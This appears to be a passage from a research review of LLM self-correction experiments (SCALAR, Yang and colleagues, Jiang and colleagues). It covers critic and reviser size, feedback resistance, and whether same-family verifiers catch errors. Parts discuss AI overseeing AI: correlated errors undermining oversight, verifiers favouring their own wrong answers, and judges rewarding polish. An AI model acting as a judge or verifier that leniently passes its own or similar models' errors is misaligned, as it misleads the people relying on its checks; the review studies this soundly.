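An actor that fails in SCALAR gets another attempt, a signal that its last one was not good enough, and advice from a critic that has the solution. Niarchos and colleagues did not test retries without this feedback, so the score gains combine all three effects.

The stopping rule makes the missing comparison more important. The loop ends as soon as an answer passes, so the damage rate is zero by design. The same was true in the 2023 tests by Huang and colleagues, where the gains disappeared without such a rule.

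Repeated attempts can achieve a lot under such a rule. If an actor makes four independent attempts, each with probability q of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − q)⁴

With q at 23%, this comes to about 65%, which matches the 70B model's pass rate on the correlation problem. On the string problem, q would need to be about 13% to match its rate of 41.7%. These values of q are hypothetical, but each run records whether the first attempt passed, so the researchers could compare them with the actual rates. If the actual first-attempt rates are well below 23% and 13%, the critic helped more than fresh attempts would have.

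Niarchos and colleagues argue that the improvement needed the critic loop, and they contrast it with poor results from repeated rethinking on other physics problems. That evidence comes from Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, who used TPBench, a set of new theoretical physics problems. In their rethinking condition, a model received a summary of its previous reasoning and an instruction to reconsider the problem, with no criticism. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the two hardest levels were:

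| Method | Level 4, 14 problems | Level 5, 11 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, on average | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Four extra rounds of rethinking | 68.6% | 28.2% |
| Majority vote among 50 attempts | 78.6% | 36.4% |
| At least one of 50 attempts right | 85.7% | 63.6% |

Niarchos and colleagues are right that rethinking alone did little. But Gao and colleagues scored the answer from a fixed round, while SCALAR stops as soon as a judge with the solution finds a passing answer. The last row of the table is closer to SCALAR's rule, because it counts a problem as solved if a checker with the answer finds any successful attempt. Extra attempts without any criticism raised that score by 34 points on the hardest problems, though this was with 50 attempts, and SCALAR allows four or five.

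Independent attempts may also be a harder baseline to beat than self-revision for models like SCALAR's. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compared the two for QwQ and for a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained the same way as SCALAR's 70B. For the same number of generated tokens, independent attempts were much more likely to include a correct solution than repeated self-revision was.

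Jiang and colleagues provide better evidence for the value of the advice itself. Their critics also had the correct answers, but in one condition the actor saw only the sentence "The answer is wrong!" One of their actors was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model from which DeepSeek made its 70B version. After up to ten rounds, this actor scored 26.7 points higher on AIME with detailed comments from GPT-4.1 mini than with that sentence alone, a difference of eight questions out of 30. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, the difference was 6.6 points.

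Some of that advantage may come from leaked solution steps. The same is true of SCALAR, where the only protection against leaks is an instruction to the critic. A good deal of SCALAR's gain probably comes from the comments, but the experiment does not show how much.

### Tone and personas

Haiku scored better with gentler criticism. Its average score was above the baseline for each problem with pedagogical, lenient and default feedback, and below it with strict and adversarial feedback. A test across all five strategies gave p = 0.012 for the mean score per turn, so differences at least this large would arise about 1.2% of the time if the strategies were equivalent. The same test on pass rates gave p = 0.69, which is no evidence of a difference. Niarchos and colleagues caution against reading the result as a strict ranking.

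Neither DeepSeek actor showed a reliable effect of feedback style. For the 70B model, the p-values were 0.61 for mean score and 0.17 for pass rate, and for the 8B model they were 0.10 and 0.22. Lenient feedback ranked first for both models, and pooling their results gave it a weak advantage, but only under QwQ's scoring. Harsh feedback was not consistently the best in any of the three pairings.

The two Haiku measures could give different results without contradicting each other. On the correlation and decay problems together, only 40 of Haiku's 383 runs failed, or about eight per strategy, which is too few to detect a modest difference in pass rates. Mean score per turn also rewards speed. For example, a hypothetical run that scores 60 and then passes with 90 averages 75, while one that scores 60 twice before passing with 90 averages 70. Gentle feedback may have helped Haiku improve faster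 without changing how often it succeeded.

The difference might also come from the judge alone. The judge reads the critic's comments, and it may rate a solution lower when a blunt list of errors follows it than when encouragement does. First-turn scores can test this, because the actor writes its first answer before it receives any feedback. Those scores should be equal under all five strategies, apart from chance. If harsh critics were already associated with lower scores on the first turn, their tone would be affecting the judge.

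The statistical evidence is moderate at best. Niarchos and colleagues tested two measures for each of three actors and did not correct their p-values for the number of tests. Six independent tests with no real effect would produce at least one p-value of 0.012 or lower about 7% of the time. The 83 Haiku runs on the decay problem also covered 60 combinations of persona and strategy, so some combinations had at most one run. The test used raw scores, so any strategy with more runs on the easier problem would have had an advantage. The pattern looked the same in a separate comparison that adjusted for the problem, but the researchers did not test that comparison for significance.

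The sample size also limits what we can conclude from the null results for DeepSeek. Each strategy had 180 runs per actor, so the 70B model's pass rate could differ by almost ten points between two strategies without being clearly distinguishable from chance. The data make a large benefit from harsh criticism unlikely, but they can't rule out a small benefit or a small harm.

Personas had even less effect. Across 12 personas, with 75 runs each, the 70B model's mean scores ranged only from 69.4 to 74.1, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.99). A few tests on the 8B model produced low p-values, but these were not consistent across measures and judges. Calling Haiku an expert did not help on the two Peskin and Schroeder problems, where it averaged 74.1 points with that prompt and 75.5 when the prompt did not mention expertise.

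### Do the pairings differ in the way their labels suggest?

Niarchos and colleagues call the Haiku pairing asymmetric and the DeepSeek pairings same-family, and conclude that the critic's strategy matters most clearly in the asymmetric setting. But these labels overlap. Haiku and Sonnet are also a same-family pair in the usual sense, since they share a developer and a model line. The pairing with the 8B DeepSeek actor is also asymmetric in size, since the actor has about a ninth as many parameters as its critic. That pairing showed no reliable effect of tone, so a difference in size is not enough to produce one.

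The two DeepSeek models are also less closely related than their names suggest, because they have different base models. DeepSeek made both by distillation, which means training an existing smaller model on reasoning written by a much larger one. The 70B model started as Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the series. The 8B model started as Alibaba's Qwen3 8B Base and was trained on reasoning from a later version of the same large model, according to LM Studio's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B GGUF*.

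The 8B and 70B models differ in base model and teacher as well as size, but their naming makes this easy to miss. Ollama, a tool for running open models, distributes both as "deepseek-r1", the name that SCALAR's logs recorded for the 8B model. When the new version came out in 2025, Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528* that the command for the 8B model now fetched one based on Qwen, while a week earlier it had fetched one based on Llama. Niarchos and colleagues give the 8B model's full name, so it is clear which one they used, but they treat the comparison with the 70B as a test of scale within one family.

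Size is a poor guide to ability here. According to the model page *DeepSeek R1*, the 8B model scores 86.0% on the 2024 AIME, while *DeepSeek-R1* reports 79.8% for the original full-size R1, which has 671 billion parameters. On GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, the full-size model does better, scoring 71.5% to the 8B model's 61.1%. This fits the SCALAR results, where the small actor kept up on a long calculation but fell behind on a problem that tests physical concepts. The evidence is only indirect, because these scores compare the 8B model with the full-size R1, not with the 70B critic.

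*Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) also found a mismatch between size and ability, with Qwen2.5-32B beating Llama-3.3-70B both before and after each had learned from R1's reasoning. That Qwen model is a generation older than the base of SCALAR's 8B actor, but the result shows that a Llama-based critic with more parameters than the actor isn't necessarily more capable.

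The Haiku and DeepSeek runs differed in more than the models' developer. Haiku had a different critic, one more attempt per run, and a different judge deciding when to stop, and its tone result comes from two problems rather than three. Any of these differences could explain why tone appeared to matter only for Haiku. A much more direct test of asymmetry would keep Haiku as the actor and replace Sonnet with a second copy of Haiku, or change the size of one role at a time, as Yang, Harris and colleagues did with actor, critic and reviser.

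### Where the scores stop rising

An average gain of 13 points can hide very different runs. Some actors passed at the first attempt and gained nothing, some recovered after feedback, and others never passed. To look at progress inside a run, Niarchos and colleagues calculated the average change in score from one answer to the next for each starting score:

v(s) = E[sₜ₊₁ − sₜ | sₜ ≈ s]

Here sₜ is the score at turn t, and E is the average over all recorded steps that began near score s. The next answer tends to be better when v(s) is positive. At a score where v(s) falls to zero, which the researchers call a fixed point, the next answer is no better on average.

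On the correlation problem, the 8B and 70B DeepSeek actors both kept improving until they reached high scores. On the decay problem, the 8B model stopped improving near 63 points, while the 70B model kept improving over most of the score range. On the string problem, both stopped improving near 63. Niarchos and colleagues conclude that a larger actor can get past the stall on easier problems but not on the hardest one.

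A score of 63 usually means a partly correct solution. For example, a solution with errors in 10 to 30% of its steps could earn 33 points for correctness and six on each of the other five criteria. The researchers found that weak justification was the most persistent shortfall across the rubric, but justification is worth only ten points, so it alone cannot explain why scores stalled 37 points below the maximum.

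Individual runs can still be changing when the average change is zero. For example, four invented runs that start near 63 could change by +20, +4, −10 and −14 points. The curve also leaves out runs that passed immediately, and runs that pass later contribute no further steps, so the data at higher scores come increasingly from solutions that look good but still have a wrong final answer.

Noise in the judge's marks could create a similar curve. Suppose feedback did nothing, every unfinished solution deserved 63 points, and the judge's marks scattered around that value. A solution that received 75 would lose 12 points on average at the next marking, and one that received 50 would gain 13. The curve would slope downwards and cross zero at 63. The researchers checked whether a run's earlier score helped to predict its next change and found little sign that it did. That check cannot rule out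 noise, because earlier scores would not help in this example either.

The pass rates are firmer evidence that many runs got stuck. On the string problem, 58% of the 70B model's runs and 66% of the 8B model's ended without a pass. Both actors had the same critic and judge, though, so the actors themselves may not be the problem. The 70B critic may have failed to explain what was missing even though it had the solution, or QwQ may have marked this two-part problem erratically. The judge also scored the critic's comments for accuracy, depth and usefulness. Those scores could help to distinguish poor advice from good advice that the actor failed to use, but Niarchos and colleagues left them for later work.

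Actors sometimes fail to use good advice, partly because they repeat their mistakes. Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce this repetition in two Llama 4 models by making their output more random at each round, which helped very little. They then had the models write 25 answers per round and discard any that matched an earlier wrong one. Accuracy rose further but stayed below what full use of the feedback would have achieved.

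### Textbook problems and open ones

The models may have seen all three problems in training. The textbooks date from 1995 and 1998, and worked solutions to both circulate online. DeepSeek removed training passages that shared ten-word sequences with its own evaluation questions, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this does not catch paraphrases. The filter also did not check for SCALAR's problems, which were not among those evaluations, or cover the data on which the Llama and Qwen base models had already been trained.

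Memorisation would affect the revised answers as well as the first attempt. An actor that has partly memorised a published solution may need only a small hint to reproduce the rest, and a critic with the reference solution can easily give one. The gain would then overstate how much the same advice would help on a new problem. Repeating the experiment on unpublished problems, or on altered versions of these three with different answers, would show how large this effect is.

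For open problems, Niarchos and colleagues suggest that a physicist could take over part of the critic's role, and that simulations, experiments or proof checkers could replace the judge. Gao and colleagues tested one such check. Their verifier breaks a solution into about eight steps and checks most of them by writing a short program that recomputes the result with SymPy, a symbolic algebra tool. It then uses these checks to choose among 50 attempts, without access to the correct answer.

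On the hardest TPBench problems, using a verifier with SymPy to choose among attempts raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 29.3% for an average attempt to 54.5%, or six of 11 problems. When the same model graded its attempts without the tool, its choices scored 27.3%, slightly worse than an average attempt. A critic without the solution may therefore need some way to calculate. The verifier could use SymPy to check ordinary algebra and standard integrals, but not general tensor calculations or advanced path integrals, and it sometimes marked down correct steps because it could not confirm them.

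## Which role needs the stronger model

SCALAR's pairings differed in several ways at once, so they could not show which role benefits most from a stronger model. In August 2026, Yang, Harris and colleagues tested this by varying the size of the actor, critic or reviser while keeping the other two fixed. They used six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion.

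The five tasks had 320 to 500 examples each. In meeting planning, the models arranged a day of appointments, and a plan scored zero if it broke any constraint. The models also summarised news articles, solved logic-grid puzzles, made slow programs faster without changing what they do, and supplied a missing sentence in a story. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scores as the size of the model in each role varied. The gaps are in percentage points for the first four tasks and in points on a score given by GPT-4 for the story task.

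| Task | Model family | Actor | Critic | Reviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting planning | Qwen3 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 |
| | Gemma 3 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| News summaries | Qwen3 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| | Gemma 3 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| Logic puzzles | Qwen3 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| | Gemma 3 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 17.5 |
| Code optimisation | Qwen3 | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |
| | Gemma 3 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
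| Story sentence | Qwen3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| | Gemma 3 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

The critic's size mattered least in every row. Yang and colleagues also conclude that the reviser's size matters most, but this holds on every task only for Qwen3. With Gemma 3, the actor's size mattered more than the reviser's on summaries, puzzles and code. The ranges also depend heavily on how badly the smallest model does, and Qwen3's smallest model is smaller than Gemma 3's. The 50-point range on code is a good reason not to use a 0.6B reviser, but it doesn't show how much worse a 14B reviser would do than a 32B one.

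A strong reviser can make up for some weakness in the actor. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), a test of small models writing code, a 1.5B actor with a 3B reviser did as well as a 3B model in both roles. This worked only when the first draft was close enough to a correct program for the reviser to fix it. In the Qwen3 code test, the reviser always had 32B parameters, but the score still varied by 28 points with the actor's size.

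### What a larger critic adds

A small critic was still better than none. Yang and colleagues compared a loop that used the 0.6B critic with one in which the reviser rewrote the draft without comments. Adding the critic raised scores by about 10 points on meeting planning, 8 on puzzles, 9 to 11 on code, 5 on summaries and 4 on stories.

The critic's comments are themselves extra computation, which weakens the argument that the gain can't come from extra computation alone. Each output was limited to 700 tokens, which is tight for working out a schedule, and the critique gave the system up to 700 more. Lee's results suggest that a fairer baseline would let the reviser write its own notes, of the same length as the critique, before rewriting.

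To find out why the critic's size mattered so little, the researchers hand-scored 50 comments per task from the 0.6B critic and 50 from the 32B critic. On the puzzles, 64% of the small critic's comments and 70% of the large one's were not misleading, a difference of three comments. With samples this small, the true gap could easily be zero or as large as 20 points. The large critic also found more of the errors, and this difference was clearer.

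In one meeting-planning example, Ronald is available from 9:30 to 11:30 and needs 75 minutes, and Nancy is available from 11:15 to noon and needs 30. The actor scheduled Ronald from 9:30 to 10:30 and Nancy from 10:50 to 11:20. The 0.6B critic flagged that Ronald's meeting was 15 minutes too short. The 32B critic also flagged that Nancy's meeting began before she was available.

A reviser that sees only the small critic's comment would extend Ronald's meeting to 10:45, keep the 20 minutes for travel, and reach Nancy at 11:05. If it also checked her hours, it would wait until 11:15 and the plan would be valid, even though the critic missed that error. Otherwise it would start the meeting at 11:05, and the plan would still score zero. In the tests of critic size, the reviser always had at least 8 billion parameters, so it may often have caught errors that a small critic missed. A weak reviser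 might depend more on a good critic.

The critic's size also matters more than the comparison with the other roles suggests. On news summaries with Qwen3, scores varied by 8 points depending on the critic's size, while adding the smallest critic raised them by only about 5.

Neither critic was very reliable, however, so better criticism could still help despite the small difference between them. *RefineBench* (2025) tested more reliable feedback by telling models which parts of an answer needed revision, without explaining how to fix them. With this feedback, Llama 3.1 70B's pass rate rose from 4.7% to 69.7% after four revisions, but it stayed below 5% when the model had to find the faults itself. The 8B version often couldn't use the feedback and reached only 30.1%, while the 405B version reached 64.9%.

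A critic's ability should also matter more when the critic decides whether an answer gets revised. Yang and colleagues' reviser rewrites every draft, whereas *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) studies a loop in which the critic can approve an answer. As the title indicates, a more capable critic is better at choosing which answers to reject, but not at repairing them. In one example, a critic rejected the correct answer to a circle-counting problem, 17, and the actor changed it to 7. In another, the weakest critic approved an answer of 6 when the right answer was 133. The researchers chose these examples for clarity, so they don't indicate how often such mistakes happen.

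### Revisions that make the draft worse

Yang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of task and reviser size. With 32B Qwen3 models as actor and critic, revision lowered the score in 12 of them. The 0.6B reviser lowered it on all five tasks, while the 14B and 32B revisers never did. With 14B models as actor and critic, revision lowered the score in 9 combinations, and with 8B models in 8. The increase with model size fits the break-even rule, since a better first draft leaves more for a weak reviser to damage, although the critic's size changed along with the actor's.

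The researchers inspected 50 cases in which the 0.6B reviser made the draft worse. In all of them, the 32B reviser did better with the same draft and comments. In 41 cases, the critique was not misleading, but the small reviser changed correct parts of the answer while trying to follow it. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the 32B reviser ignored. The sample includes only failures, so it doesn't show how often a small reviser fails, but it does suggest that bad advice was not the main cause. The comments were good in 82% of these failures, whereas only 70% of the 32B critic's comments on the puzzles were good overall.

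A two-house puzzle from the experiment's prompts makes it easy to see how good advice can lead to a worse answer. Eric and Arnold live in two houses, one colonial and one Victorian, and use two different phones. Eric lives to the left of the person with the iPhone, and the person with the Samsung lives in the Victorian house. The draft says:

| | House 1 | House 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Eric | Arnold |
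| Style | colonial | Victorian |
| Phone | Samsung | iPhone |

The critique is correct that House 1 has the Samsung and must therefore be Victorian. The two houses must have different styles, so House 2 must become colonial, although the critique doesn't include this step. A good reviser swaps the styles and leaves the other four cells alone.

A weak reviser might change only House 1, which would leave two Victorian houses. Or it might swap the phones, which would put the Samsung in the Victorian house but give Eric the iPhone, breaking the first clue. That swap would address the criticism but reduce the number of correct cells from four out of six to two.

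Repairing an error can also take much more work than finding it. In another example from the prompts, a plan schedules Emily at 8:08 p.m. and Joseph at 9:09 p.m., though both are available only until mid-afternoon. The critic only has to compare each meeting time with that person's hours, while the reviser has to move both meetings ahead of the evening appointment with Kevin, choose a new route across San Francisco and recalculate every arrival time. This may be why the reviser's size mattered so much more than the critic's on this task.

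It is easier to tell whether the critic or the reviser failed when a program can test the result. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), models build web pages, and automated browser checks test whether each feature works. In one case, the reviser failed to carry out good advice, but another revision based on the same critique followed it and passed. Whether a revision follows the advice therefore depends partly on chance, and where a reliable test exists, it may be worth generating several revisions from one critique. In another case, the critic correctly noticed that some counts were missing from a page but suggested the wrong fix, so the counts were still missing after the reviser made the suggested change.

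Yang and colleagues allowed only one round of revision. With more rounds, a small critic could find errors it missed the first time, but a weak reviser would have more chances to make the answer worse. All three models in each loop came from the same family and may have missed the same errors, so the results may understate how much a critic from another family would help.

### Actors with near-perfect feedback

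If the reviser is the bottleneck, even very good feedback should leave errors uncorrected. Jiang and colleagues tested this on nine tasks, including competition maths, science questions, trivia and multiplication. Their critic had access to the correct answer, the reviser's earlier attempts and the earlier comments, but it could not reveal the answer.

They also had three Llama models write their own critiques after seeing the solution. These critiques generally helped more than just saying the answer was wrong, but less than GPT-4.1 mini's comments. For Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4.1 mini's comments beat the bare statement by 33.3 points on AIME and 13.1 on GPQA. Feedback from Claude 3.7 and o4-mini was about as good as GPT-4.1 mini's, so once the critic had the solution, using a more capable or more expensive model than GPT-4.1 mini seemed to add little.

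On GPQA, the best models ended 3 to 8% below the target, which is the accuracy they would have reached by using the feedback fully. This shortfall was much smaller than on AIME. Faulty feedback lowers the target. Both versions of Claude 3.7 were almost perfectly accurate on ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model got more than 20% right when multiplying in base 16.

The researchers then had o4-mini classify the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 never got right. Depending on the task, it attributed 63 to 100% of them to the actor not using good feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. The highest percentages come from very few questions, though. AIME has only 30 questions, so a shortfall of 15 to 25% is about five to seven of them.

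Jiang and colleagues call this failure "feedback resistance", though the term covers actors that cannot use the advice as well as those that do not accept it. In one of their examples, the actor had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout answered 1/4 because it assumed that the central region was a rectangle with sides half as long. The critic explained that the boundaries were generally slanted lines halfway between the centre and each corner. The model wrote that its understanding had changed, but then described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again.

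The right answer is 1/2. Splitting the rectangle into quarters at its centre puts the centre and one corner of the rectangle at opposite corners of each quarter. The line of points equally far from both passes through the middle of the quarter and halves its area, so half of every quarter is closer to the centre. The feedback described the boundary correctly but did not suggest splitting the rectangle into quarters. Llama may have accepted the criticism without being able to finish the solution. The actors reported understanding the feedback in over 95% of cases, but that is not good evidence that they could use it.

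In another example, Llama 4 Scout had good reason to keep its original answer. A multiple-choice question asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also called the Green Revolution. The model chose wheat and mentioned Norman Borlaug, whose wheat breeding in Mexico is the usual starting point in histories of the subject. The answer key listed a different crop. The critic could not name that crop, so it told the model to work out which crop came first, and the model chose wheat again. Jiang and colleagues still count this as resistance.

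### Why good feedback fails

The researchers found little support for several simple explanations. Harder problems did not always make feedback less effective, since Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. Familiarity with the subject didn't explain Llama 3.3's results on factual questions either, since those results had no consistent relationship with how often people viewed the relevant Wikipedia pages.

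Questions that no model could answer also explained few of the failures. Of the GPQA questions that at least one of three Llama models got wrong, only 7% were missed by all three, and for five-digit multiplication the figure was under 1%. On AIME, however, all three failed on five of the 14 questions that any of them missed, so hard questions probably explain some of the failures there.

Confidence was a better predictor. Jiang and colleagues measured it by sampling 50 answers from a model after it had received feedback, then calculating the entropy of those answers:

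H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the estimated probability of the i-th distinct answer. H is zero if all 50 answers agree and rises as they become more varied. The repair rate was close to zero when H was low and between 0.4 and 0.8 when H was high, so confident models corrected fewer of their errors.

This result is partly circular, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times after reading the feedback will probably give it again on its next attempt. A measure based on the probability the model assigned to its first answer, before any feedback, did not reliably predict improvement. The entropy result may therefore help identify questions on which another round would be wasted, but it doesn't explain why the model got stuck.

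The most effective remedy the researchers tried was to discard answers that matched earlier wrong ones. But users usually don't know which answers were wrong. On a multiple-choice question, discarding wrong answers also helps by leaving fewer options to choose from, even if the actor has learned nothing from the critique. Jiang and colleagues suggest training actors to use feedback better and critics to give more useful advice. Later work on critics trained for a particular actor has tried to do this.

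### How actor size changes the value of feedback

Jiang and colleagues did not test small actors. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* compared Gemini 3 Flash with the much smaller Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples from real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer. The study used only objections that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, and left out matters of taste. Each model revised the answer with and without the user's comment.

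A small actor can gain more percentage points from feedback than a larger one and still fix a smaller share of its failures. With the comment, Gemini went from resolving the user's issue in 70% of cases to 89%, and Qwen, the smaller model, went from 26% to 53%. The share of unresolved cases fell by 63% for Gemini and 36% for Qwen. SCALAR's 8B actor also gained about as much as the 70B model from the same critic but still finished behind it.

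These percentages are rough because another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each issue had been resolved. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with a human annotator was only 0.24 on 63 real examples, but 0.81 on planted errors. The judge also checked whether the revision did what the user asked, so a model that accepted a mistaken objection could count as resolving the issue.

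The tests with planted errors, which are more reliable, also varied how explicit the feedback was. When the feedback explained how to fix the error, the small model's success rate rose by about 32 points. Feedback that only identified the problem raised it by about 17 points, and a bare statement that something was wrong raised it by about 10. The large model gained about 9, 6 and 3 points from the same three kinds of feedback. A small actor therefore benefits most from a critic that proposes a specific repair.

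In *Feedback Over Form*, models revised their code using feedback from running it. They usually fixed errors that crashed the program, such as an undefined name, because the error message identified the cause. They rarely fixed logic errors, because a failed test shows only that the result is wrong.

A judge model may miss an improvement that feedback produced. The researchers took the planted-error cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the better of the two revisions. It chose the corrected answer 81% of the time for Qwen's revisions but only 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's. Revisions without feedback changed style more often than content, and the judge seems to have favored the more polished writing.

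The judge's strength relative to the actor also matters. When Qwen judged its own revisions, it chose the corrected answer 68% of the time, 13 points less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Models tend to be worse at judging errors that they can't fix without help. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the corrected answer 88% of the time if it had fixed the same error unaided, but 72% of the time if it had needed feedback.

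## Reviewers from the same model family and from another

A critic from another developer learned from different data than the actor did, so it may catch errors that a critic from the actor's own family would miss. For example, if the actor learned a false claim about a drug, a critic from the same family may well have learned it too, and would not flag the error.

A related critic could also have an advantage. It has the same knowledge of tools and conventions as the actor, so it may raise fewer mistaken objections, and its comments may be easier for the actor to carry out. There is little direct evidence on that last point, because most experiments on model family measure whether a reviewer detects errors or selects right answers, and a reviewer can get better at both without improving the actor's revisions.

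### Mistakes that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second group of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

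Shared origins account for some of this. In the second group, pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 points more often than other pairs, and a shared architecture added about 8 points. In the first group, the company effect was only about 2 points, while each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy went with about 5 more points of agreement. Two strong models from different companies may therefore share more errors than two weak ones from the same company. Some of that overlap might come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys, where two accurate models would give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

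Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so researchers correct for this with a measure called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. For two models with 90% accuracy, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A κ of 0 means the overlap is no greater than chance, and a κ of 1 means the models fail on exactly the same questions.

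In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure to account for which wrong answer each model favoured, and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. They also had nine models judge the free-form answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

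Self-review is probably least likely to fix the errors a model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 repeated it (*Too Consistent to Detect*). Compared with small models, larger models made far fewer errors of other kinds but about as many self-consistent ones. Majority voting also fails to correct these errors.

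A second model may help here. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Kim and colleagues found a higher agreement of 60%, but they counted only questions that both models missed, and each question had just three wrong answers. Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions and counted all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the much larger Llama got right.

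### Accepting and rejecting answers

The broadest comparison of families comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who tested 37 models on nine tasks ranging from Sudoku to expert-level science questions. Their critic is a verifier, which reasons about an answer and then only accepts or rejects it. The actor can keep writing new answers until the verifier accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the researchers expect accuracy to approach the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. They define the benefit as

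verifier gain = precision − actor's accuracy

If the actor is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a fraction A of right answers and a fraction B of wrong ones, then

precision = pA/(pA + (1 − p)B)

Suppose an actor is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers. If the verifier also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, precision is 77%, a gain of 17 points. If it accepts 70% of the wrong ones because it shares the actor's mistakes, the gain is only 6 points. Although the formula describes a limit, it predicted the results of real resampling fairly well when the researchers allowed up to ten attempts.

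Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked another family's. The difference was clearest for the strong reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which produced almost no gain when verifying their own answers, a small gain for other models in their family and the largest gain for other families. One reason may be that they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

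Lu and colleagues then paired the three smallest models from each of four families, giving 24 same-family pairs and 108 cross-family pairs. For each pair, they measured how similar the two models' written solutions were and how often the verifier accepted wrong answers. In both groups, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar. Gains also fell as similarity rose among the cross-family pairs, but gains among the same-family pairs were too small to show a strong trend.

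The family labels need care, as they did in SCALAR. Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as two families, although Alibaba made both, and their DeepSeek models are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Half of the 108 cross-family pairs therefore consist of two models descended from Qwen, and the other half include a Llama model. If shared descent matters, the comparison may understate what an unrelated verifier would add.

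Differences in ability could have the opposite effect. The hypothetical verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones raises an actor's accuracy by 17 points if it starts at 60%, but by only 5 points if it starts at 90%. The other models in Qwen3's family are stronger on average than the outside models it checks, so it has more room to improve the outside models' answers even if it judges both groups equally well.

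Outside verifiers also do better when measured by how often they accept wrong answers, a rate that does not depend on this arithmetic. More accurate models accepted wrong answers more often from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less often from other families. However, a strong family's errors may be harder for any verifier to spot, so a fairer test would give every verifier the same wrong answers.

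### Does a model favour its own errors?

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, ran such a test on six models that answer questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers when they checked them in a fresh session. The researchers then had all six models judge every model's wrong answers, without revealing which model had written them, and collected 122,364 judgments. Their analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the verifiers were and how convincing each model's errors were.

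All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At these ratios, a verifier that accepted 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

A model might favour its own answers whether they are right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this on 1,200 answers, half of them right. The models favoured their own right answers, but they favoured their own wrong answers by 7.1 points more on average. One model, Gemma 4, accounted for more than half of that average, and for three of the six models the difference was within the noise. General self-preference therefore explains part of the effect, and perhaps most of it for some models.

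Hiding the first answer did not help much. When the models answered again without seeing it, they repeated the error or gave a compatible answer in 79% of cases. In a separate check of the same experiment, only about 8% of the new answers were right. The researchers compared each model with the other five as a group, so their results are evidence against self-review but don't show whether another model from the same family would do better.

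### Written reviews by Claude, Gemini and GPT

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers that list errors, which is closer to what a critic does. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each, for 150 in total: one false fact, one inconsistency, one failure to handle its context, one recoverability gap and one missing function per text.

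Claude reviewed the texts in the session where it wrote them, in a second pass within that session, in a fresh session with the original request, and in a fresh session with only the text. The outside reviewers were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, each with and without the original request. The ten conditions produced 900 reviews.

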